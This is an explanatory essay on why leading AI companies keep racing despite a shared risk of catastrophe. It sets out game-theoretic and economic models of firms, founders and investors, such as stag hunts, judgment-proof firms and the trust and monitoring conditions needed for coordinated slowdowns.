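# Why competitive pressure persists among firms facing shared catastrophic risk

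## Why the question is a puzzle

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The heads of several of these companies say in public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, which on the scale they describe would ruin their own firms along with everyone else. They also say they would rather go more slowly. Yet by most accounts the firms are racing, in the sense that each develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would if a single rule bound them all. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations, and which of them are correct affects what could bring about pacing, meaning deliberately slower development (at the extreme, a pause) that lets safety work keep up.

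Two conversations at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026 illustrate the problem. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of competition under threat of disaster, quotes his answer: "I think so." Hassabis also appeared on a panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Hassabis thought that AI with the full range of human abilities was perhaps five to ten years away, while Amodei thought one or two years possible. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast might be good, though it "would require some coordination". Amodei said that he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton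 Beddoes of *The Economist*, said that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

Fudenberg and Koh use that last remark to introduce a model of rival firms, but Amodei was talking about rival states, China above all. He was far more hopeful about firms. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". Rivalry with China limits how far American firms could slow down together, but it does not explain why companies that share a government and a professed fear compete so hard with each other, or show whether Amodei's confidence is well founded. The question was still open in September 2026, when the four biggest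 AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but had yet to find a way of keeping to it.

Pollution is the textbook case of a firm gaining by harming others, and it differs from catastrophic AI risk in who bears the harm. A mill that empties its waste into a river harms the towns downstream, while its owner lives upstream and drinks clean water. Economists call such harm an externality, an effect of a firm's action that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as its buyer. Nobody expects self-interest alone to clean up the river, because the polluter escapes most of the harm.

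A shared catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that any one AI firm can cause and that harms every firm, including the one responsible, as well as the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a disaster ends the profits of all firms for good. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, whose working paper UChicago News covers in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, also assume that a catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one caused it. One might therefore expect each firm to take precautions without any prompting.

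A mill owner who shares a river with twenty other mills might not install a filter, because he would pay the full price and the water would stay almost as dirty. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that, for much the same reason, firms may go on racing even when the expected value of reaching human-level AI has become negative. A firm that drops out is still exposed to the risk its rivals create. Suppose, for illustration, that the rivals' work carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and that one more entrant raises it to 11 per cent. By staying out, the firm avoids only one percentage point of risk and gives up its whole chance of winning. As Dziuda told UChicago News, firms in that position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

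### Who competes, and for what

The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; DeepSeek is the best known of several Chinese developers. They compete partly for revenue, which Amodei told the Davos panel rises steeply with the ability of a firm's models. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and those sales could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A more speculative prize is a permanent lead, which a small one might become if AI systems learn to build their own successors. Hassabis called the full closing of that self-improvement loop "an unknown", but believing it possible is enough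 to make a firm fear coming second.

This kind of competition is at least partly a contest, in which the division of a prize depends on who is ahead, so one side's gain is partly another's loss. When two colleagues apply for the same promotion, each can improve her chances by working late, but if both do, neither is closer to getting the job. Ordinary commerce is less of a contest because a better product can enlarge the market for everyone.

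It remains unclear how much of a contest AI development is. Askell and her co-authors, then at OpenAI, list the advantages of moving first, including early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers, and customers who find it costly to switch. They also acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can borrow from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If moving first is worth little in AI, firms have much less reason to trade safety for speed, and Askell and her co-authors describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. But they note that firms may compete indefinitely to stay ahead even if the race has no finishing line, and the pressure is then greatest when the gap between firms is small.

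### What a firm weighs

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, each of which advances its technology at a steady speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. Development also carries a hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler, for example, may fail this winter even if it ran without trouble for the last nine. In the model, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and never falls as the technology advances. It disappears once both firms have stopped, because the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from using it.

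The firm therefore compares the growth in its future profits with the risk of losing them all. Suppose another year of development would raise those profits by 10 per cent, while the hazard over that year is 4 per cent. The gain outweighs the risk, so the firm goes on whatever its rival does, and competition is the obstacle to restraint. If the hazard is 15 per cent instead, the obstacle is coordination, because the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If the rival carried on, the danger would remain and the firm that had stopped would lose business. (The percentages are illustrative, but the rule is Fudenberg and Koh's.)

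In this model, self-interest partly restrains firms, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational. Development then ends no later than the point where the hazard outweighs the gain, and no earlier than the point where a monopolist would stop, since a monopolist will also take some risk for profit. In several versions of the model these two points are close together, so rivalry alone need not push firms much further than a single cautious owner would go.

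Results like these describe an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, when the front rows at a concert stand, the people behind them stand too. Everyone would be more comfortable seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

Firms might promise to slow down, but others won't believe a promise that will be profitable to break later. This is called a commitment problem. A builder who has already been paid in full may sincerely promise to return next week to finish a roof, but the homeowner knows that by then another customer will be offering him money. An AI firm that promised to hold back would invite the same doubt, since everyone can foresee a day when moving ahead would win it the market. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that can credibly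 bind itself to slower and safer work leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists reduce the problem to two players with two options each. The table gives the standard names for what one firm receives.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm holds back** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
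| **The firm races** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

The outcome then depends on the order of the four payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S; suppose they are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Racing earns the firm 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. The firm therefore races in either case. Its rival reasons the same way, so both end with 2 when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Better information does not help, because a firm would still race if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

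In a stag hunt, R is above T, T above P, and P above S. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. With R at 4, T at 3, P at 2 and S at 1, the best reply to restraint is restraint and the best reply to racing is racing. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both players do better in the one where they show restraint. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the sucker's payoff, S, falls to minus 8, the firm must be about 91 per cent sure. Two firms that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing just because each has moderate doubts about the other.

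Askell and her co-authors name five conditions that favour cooperation between AI companies, and four of them correspond to these letters. R is high when firms share large gains from cooperating. S is not too low when a firm loses little by showing restraint that others don't return, and T is modest when a firm gains little by exploiting another's restraint. P is low when all firms lose heavily if nobody cooperates. The fifth condition, trust between developers, concerns whether each expects the others to cooperate, which decides the outcome of a stag hunt.

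Shared catastrophic risk lowers every payoff in which somebody races, including T, because a firm that races ahead alone can destroy itself along with its rival. It barely changes R. A large enough danger could therefore push T below R and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Whether AI is dangerous enough to do this depends on the size of the risk and how much the winner stands to gain.

Hassabis's remarks at Davos do not settle which game the firms are in. Fudenberg and Koh take them to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same, as in a stag hunt. But a person can favour a pause that everybody joins merely because mutual restraint (R) is better than mutual racing (P), which is true in both games. The telling question would be whether a firm would stop if it knew that its rivals had stopped and would not start again, though an executive has little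 to lose by saying yes.

Bueno de Mesquita observes that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep pace. This makes such statements weaker evidence of virtue, but not insincere, because a firm in either game has good commercial reasons to want every firm bound.

### Four explanations

On one account, a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much the public loses, so it accepts gambles that the public would refuse. Another holds that firms would be willing to slow down together, but none will go first without assurance that its rivals will follow. Some writers argue that the firm least worried about catastrophe sets a pace that the others must match or fall behind. Sceptics of these accounts reply that the pressure to neglect safety is weaker than it looks, because customers, courts and insurers already punish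 firms for dangerous products.

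## The view that firms bear too little of the risk

A company that endangers a whole country can lose no more than its own value. Suppose an AI firm worth $1 trillion takes a shortcut that raises the chance of a catastrophe fatal to everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The firm's expected loss is $1 billion, so the shortcut pays if it brings in more than that. American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million, and the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At that value, the expected loss to 330 million Americans is $3.3 trillion. The firm's own expected loss is about 0.03 per cent of that, and the share is smaller still if people in the rest of the world are counted.

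Valuing a life at $10 million means people will typically pay about $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year on reducing AI's risk is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. No single firm has a reason to spend on that scale, because nearly all the benefit would go to people who don't pay the firm for it.

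Courts normally shift some of the risk back to firms by making them pay for the harm they do, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A haulage company with $5 million in assets, whose tanker could do $100 million of damage, has reason to take only as much care as a $5 million loss would justify. It also has little reason to insure against the other $95 million, since it would never have to pay that part itself. An AI catastrophe might also kill the claimants and destroy the courts, in which case the firm would pay nothing.

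Regulators could collect the money in advance. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes that developers post a deposit and forfeit it if they release a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. He concedes that a deposit large enough to cover global ruin would be more than anyone, including a government, could pay. A smaller deposit would still deter developers somewhat, and could match the harm from disasters that a country survives.

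The 0.03 per cent figure does not account for the fact that a firm also collects only part of the benefit it creates. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when the benefit a monopolist does not collect offsets the harm it does not bear. If customers gain $9 for every dollar of profit, a firm liable for a tenth of the harm will release its product when it is best for society. A firm that bears 0.03 per cent of the harm would need customers to gain about $3,300 for every dollar of profit, which is hard to believe even of a very useful product.

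On this view, neglect is likely to be worst for rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that fierce competition gives AI firms reason to prevent many kinds of accident, because that work also improves their products. But it argues that firms neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are evidence of haste, but a firm that fully counted the public's losses might also rush if it feared a less careful rival.

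### Risk that rivals would create anyway

A firm with a trillion dollars to lose has a motive to protect it, but that motive weakens once the firm expects a rival to run the same risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not".

Tan turns the thought into a model. His players are two states, but the algebra would be the same for two firms. Whoever deploys advanced AI first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader takes a prize worth V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

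- leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: −(1 − π)D

Suppose the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each player 1,000. Leading is then worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, while following is worth −100, so the player should lead even though it expects a loss. If a disaster costs 2,000 instead, the payoffs become −165 and −200, and leading is still better by 35. The size of the loss from disaster doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally.

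With these numbers, a player afraid of coming second will deploy as soon as the prize is worth about 11. A player that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait until the prize was worth about 122. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If the rival would also wait, the player gets zero by waiting and minus 65 by deploying, so it should wait. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025, using a model in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that in a race already under way, each side must take the other's acceleration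 as given. That assumption seems too strong for companies that can watch each other's releases and change their plans.

Tan also assumes that only the system deployed first can cause the disaster. If several firms' systems are dangerous at once, each firm adds to the total risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that mutual pausing can then be the only equilibrium. The risk from rivals still does not affect a firm's decision, but the risk the firm itself adds does, so the outcome depends on how much winning is worth.

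### The reward for coming first

Economists have studied races of this kind since the late 1970s, when they began to model firms competing for the same patent. In an early model by Glenn Loury, the first firm to make the invention takes the whole reward. A firm that spends more on research raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances, but it ignores their loss, so the firms together spend more than the invention justifies.

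*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams give up safety to get ahead, much as firms in a patent race waste money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates the model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how bad it is for a team to see a rival win safely, where 0 is as good as winning and 1 is as bad as a disaster.

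Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.4, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6 to the loser. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up would overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, because its expected payoff would then be nearly 0.8 instead of 0.6. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.5, where overtaking no longer benefits the runner-up. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 times 0.5). In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

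Both teams in this example know exactly how dangerous the race is, and they still end up with a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the winner could be fully safe. If a rival's victory were as bad as a disaster, the winner's safety would fall to 0.2.

Bova and colleagues show that how safely firms act depends heavily on the size of the prize. They study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If the two teams pledge half the prize, and value money given to good causes the same as money won by a rival, each has less to gain from winning. The leader's safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before.

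Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, before its rivals. Spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays the firm's progress to AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed.

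They find a critical market size above which firms race for a prize whose expected value is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and that doom is worth minus 10 to every firm. In a small industry with a 30 per cent chance of doom, reaching AGI first is worth 7 − 3, or 4. In a crowded industry that neglects safety, the chance of doom might be 60 per cent, which makes reaching AGI first worth 4 − 6, or minus 2. But a firm that lets a rival win faces the same risk without the prize, an expected value of minus 6, so it keeps racing.

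More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same threshold. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few competitors, extra resources may make development safer, because firms can work on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

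Competition does not always make firms rush. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release a technology now or test it first. A firm sometimes waits to learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe, and may wait longer than the two firms would jointly prefer. If the technology is likely enough to be unsafe, neither firm releases it early. These results assume that firms can stop the harm by withdrawing a product that proves unsafe, which might not be possible if they lost control of an advanced system.

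### How much of the race each force explains

A firm may race because it ignores the harm to others, or because it wants to arrive first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons. His model follows three equal labs through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

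Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A year of research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But a lab that takes longer also spends more months with dangerous systems in use, so delay is not always safer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the research outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

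The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but does not guarantee the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

In Gan's model, racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish development in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise the labs' combined payoff, the research share falls to 0.06 per cent, development takes 69 months and the risk falls to 5.8 per cent. Development can finish with so small a share only because Gan assumes that the supply of computing power doubles every six months.

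A lab that waits another month loses 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff: 0.25 per cent because it values later money slightly less, and 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize worsen. A disaster at one lab ruins all three, but the lab responsible counts only its own third of the loss. Delay must therefore remove three times as much danger before the lab accepts it, which raises the threshold to about 8.3 per cent a month. Gan can then remove either the competition for the prize or the uncounted losses and see what the labs would do.

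| What drives the labs | Hurdle for one more month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize, and each counts only its own loss | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts the loss to all three | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts only its own loss | 0.75% | 0.33% | 11.8% |
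| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 11.8 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction. If he first makes each lab count the loss to all three, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply. When a lab counts only a third of the loss, the prize weighs three times as heavily against it, so removing either force also weakens the other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the reduction.

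Gan's externality covers only the harm that labs do to one another. The common rule in his model serves only the labs' commercial interests, yet it still cuts the risk by more than 90 per cent. On these numbers, three labs that ignored 99.97 per cent of the harm could still want to slow down a great deal if all of them had to. The public's losses are a reason for even more caution than the labs would choose jointly, but they are not needed to explain why the labs race.

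The figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates of real risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75 per cent in a worked example. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. He acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the gap between the hurdles the contest accounts for. When he starts from a 25 per cent risk instead, the contest's average share of the reduction in risk drops from 65 to 44 per cent, and the externality contributes more than the contest.

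The calibration fails for some inputs. If the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes 50 per cent an equilibrium, because each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that hurrying through has a safety benefit. The calibration also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent. Delay then reduces the risk so little that ordinary impatience and disregard for rivals' losses push labs beyond the assumed speed even without a contest.

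That lower limit is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not assume development at full speed, so the risk in his scenario should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Anyone who puts the risk in the surveys' range cannot use his model to argue that the contest is the main cause of the race.

Requiring more safety work does not remove the incentive to hurry. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, racing labs increase their capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1 per cent. For the same reason, he expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

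### Investors and the cost of delay

Gan's model leaves out revenue and investors, so a three-month delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by less than 1 per cent, apart from the lost chance of winning the prize. Real firms have far more to lose. If a firm growing tenfold a year, as Amodei says Anthropic did, fell three months behind its own path, its revenue would be 44 per cent lower than otherwise for as long as that growth rate lasted, though such growth cannot last long.

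A lab that does less research can avoid some of that loss by continuing to sell its existing models and using the spare computing power to serve customers. The cost of a pause depends on whether customers are paying for today's models or for the expectation of better ones.

Spending commitments make it harder to wait. A firm that has signed long contracts for data centres must pay for them whether or not it releases a new model. Suppose it owes $60 billion a year and earns $40 billion, and investors cover the difference because they expect rapid growth. If the firm slows down, the investors may stop paying, and it fails. If it keeps going, there may be a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys it. From the firm's point of view, bankruptcy and catastrophe are equally final, so it chooses the 2 per cent. This is the judgment-proof problem again, made worse by debt. (An expectation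 of government rescue would weaken caution further, as it can in banking.)

The share sales planned by Anthropic and OpenAI add to the pressure. Investors price shares on expected growth, so a firm that announces a slowdown just before a sale should expect to raise less. On sales of this size, even a small drop in the share price would cost more than most safety programmes. Buyers will also have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested.

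Investors would matter even if every firm agreed to slow down. A common rule would stop a cautious firm from losing customers to a faster rival, but the firm would still have to pay for its data centres. Firms with large debts might resist a rule that the labs Gan describes would welcome. None of the models described here measures how strongly they would resist.

### Whether founders fear for their own lives

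A company may lose only its assets in a catastrophe, but the people who run it could die. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they believe it, they have a personal reason for caution beyond their companies' financial losses.

A founder who owns 5 per cent of a $1 trillion firm has a stake of $50 billion. A shortcut that raises the firm's value by 1 per cent is worth $500 million to him. If he thinks only of his shares, he should refuse it when it adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If he also values his life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, that limit falls only to 0.83 points. This calculation assumes that his fiftieth billion is worth as much to him as his first, which is unlikely. A founder who sees little use for more money might put his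 survival above any increase in his wealth, and would then be much more careful than one would expect from his company's finances.

However, fear of death is not always a reason to delay, because people also die of ordinary causes while they wait for better medicine. Jones reports that his 2024 work found that fairly large one-time risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A founder who expects AI to cure the diseases of old age may think waiting is dangerous too.

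A founder may also believe that his firm is safer than its rivals. In Tan's example, a founder thinks his system is 92 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's 90 per cent, which raises the advantage of leading from 35 to 56. If the loss from a disaster is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the advantage rises to 76, so a larger disaster now gives him more reason to go faster. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and cites Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Several founders can believe their firm is the safest, though they cannot all be right.

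On Gan's figures, a founder who fears for his life has a better reason to slow down. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-percentage-point reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve, but someone who cared mainly about surviving would gladly give up a commercial lead for it. A founder who keeps racing probably thinks the danger is far below 75 per cent, or doubts that his own restraint would reduce it by nearly that much.

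## The view that firms lack assurance about their rivals

A founder who doubts that stopping alone would achieve much might still stop if he knew his rivals would too. Some writers think the heads of the leading AI firms are in that position. If so, they need a way to convince each other that they will stop, and nobody has to punish them for racing.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early version of this argument in Time magazine, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). She pictured a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which everyone could reach by stepping carefully. But one person worries that Bob might sprint, and decides to sprint first because he would at least do it more carefully than Bob. Unlike an ordinary arms race, which the faster side can win, this race may drown the sprinter along with everyone else.

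### The point at which the game changes

A philosophy teacher who posts on LessWrong as Ikaxas turned the argument into arithmetic in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two developers each choose once whether to race or hold back. Winning with a safe system is worth W. Losing to a rival whose system is safe costs as much as winning gains, so it is worth −W. With probability q the winner loses control of its system, and both developers suffer a loss of size D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither does, both get zero. In the letters used earlier for the two games, the payoffs are:

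- R (both hold back) = 0
- T (racing alone) = (1 − q)W − qD
- P (both race) = −qD, because the even chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S (holding back alone) = −(1 − q)W − qD

P is always above S, so a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. If it expects its rival to hold back, it races only when T is above zero, which means (1 − q)W > qD, or q < W/(W + D). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom, q, is below W/(W + D), and a stag hunt when it is above.

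Suppose winning is worth 1 and doom costs 9. The switch then comes at 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

| Probability of doom | Racing alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

The switch point does not depend on how bad losing would be or on the odds of winning, so a worse second place cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Ikaxas uses this against the common argument that rivals cannot pause because coming second would be so terrible.

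How much assurance a firm needs depends partly on how bad losing is. With a 20 per cent chance of doom, a firm in the example should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the figure would be 62 per cent. The required confidence also rises as the chance of doom falls towards the switch point. With the example's original payoffs, it is 81 per cent when the chance of doom is 12 per cent and 90 per cent when it is 11. At exactly 10 per cent, the firm would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. Ikaxas's post notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of doom of 10 per cent or more.

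The ratio of D to W matters most, and it differs between a company and a person. Ikaxas was answering Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash is right if doom is no worse for a developer than winning is good. A firm worth $1 trillion that hopes to add $2 trillion by winning can lose only half as much as it can gain, so on its finances alone it stays in a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reaches 67%. A founder who thinks human extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good leaves the dilemma at 10%. The same company could therefore be in either game, depending on whether its investors or its founder decides.

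A firm also probably loses less by coming second than it gains by winning, since the runner-up can still run a profitable business. If the payoff from losing is −0.2 instead of −1, both firms prefer racing each other to pausing together whenever the chance of doom is below about 4 per cent, and neither has a commercial reason to want a common rule.

Analysts disagree about which game describes rivalry between states. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race for superintelligence a trust dilemma and argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also make the race extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The disagreement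 matters to firms because a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to let its companies stop.

### Firms that can see each other

In Ikaxas's model, developers choose once, without seeing each other's choices. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch their rivals and respond, which makes restraint much easier.

Suppose the hazard has just risen above the growth in profits that a firm gets from further development. If one of two firms has already stopped, the other is the only remaining source of danger. It can end that danger by stopping, and it would lose more than it gained by going on, so it stops. The first firm can predict this, so it can safely stop, knowing that its rival will see it stop and do the same at once. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms. The last one would stop if all the others had, so the second-to-last can safely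 stop before it, and so on back to the first.

But firms that stop when it suits them may stop very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a market according to who is ahead. If their unit of time is read as a year, better technology raises a firm's profits by 30 per cent a year, and customers taken from an equally advanced rival add another 50 per cent. The hazard of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year. The race ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years, by which time the chance that disaster has already struck is between 44 and 78 per cent. If the firms split the market evenly regardless of who was ahead, they would stop after one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Perfect information lets the firms avoid racing forever, but they still race for longer when being ahead wins them customers.

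The argument also requires the danger to end when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if systems already built remain dangerous. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so it weighs only the increase. For example, a firm might have profits that grow by 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 5 per cent and a hazard that rises by 3 percentage points a year. Its cost of continuing is that 3-point rise divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. The cost falls as the current hazard rises, because a firm more likely to be ruined anyway has less future profit to lose. At a hazard of 15 per cent the cost is 15 per cent, which exceeds the growth in profits, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 35 per cent the cost is only 7.5 per cent, so it continues.

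### Delay and distrust

When one firm stops, its rival may not find out right away. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the rival's work still threatens them both. If news travels slowly enough, stopping first is never worthwhile. Both firms may then race forever, which would make disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. Developing it raises a firm's own profits by 50 per cent a year and cuts its rival's by 25 per cent. The chance of disaster within a year of racing is 63 per cent, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. Stopping first is then worthwhile if the rival learns of it within 15 years on average. If the yearly chance of disaster were 42 per cent, the limit would be six years, and real firms would surely notice sooner than that.

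A shorter delay still does some harm, because each firm would prefer to stop second and enjoy a small lead. Neither will hold out for long, since the firm that outlasts the other gains only what it can earn before the news arrives. The race typically overruns by about as long as the news takes to travel. With a technology this dangerous, three extra months would add a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

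Distrust is a bigger obstacle than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. They measure trust by how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is rational, and they find three zones:

- When trust is low, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational.
- When trust is moderate, two rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever. Neither will stop first.
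- When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. Two rational firms are then unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, applied to the same dangerous technology, show how much trust a firm needs in order to stop.

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Trust needed to stop together on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
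|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes it safer to cheat on an agreed date, because a firm can keep racing, check whether its rival really stopped, and then stop only a little late. Suppose two firms each have 8 per cent trust in the other. If news takes three years, they can stop together. If an inspection system cuts the delay to one year, they no longer can, and neither is willing to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about six months.

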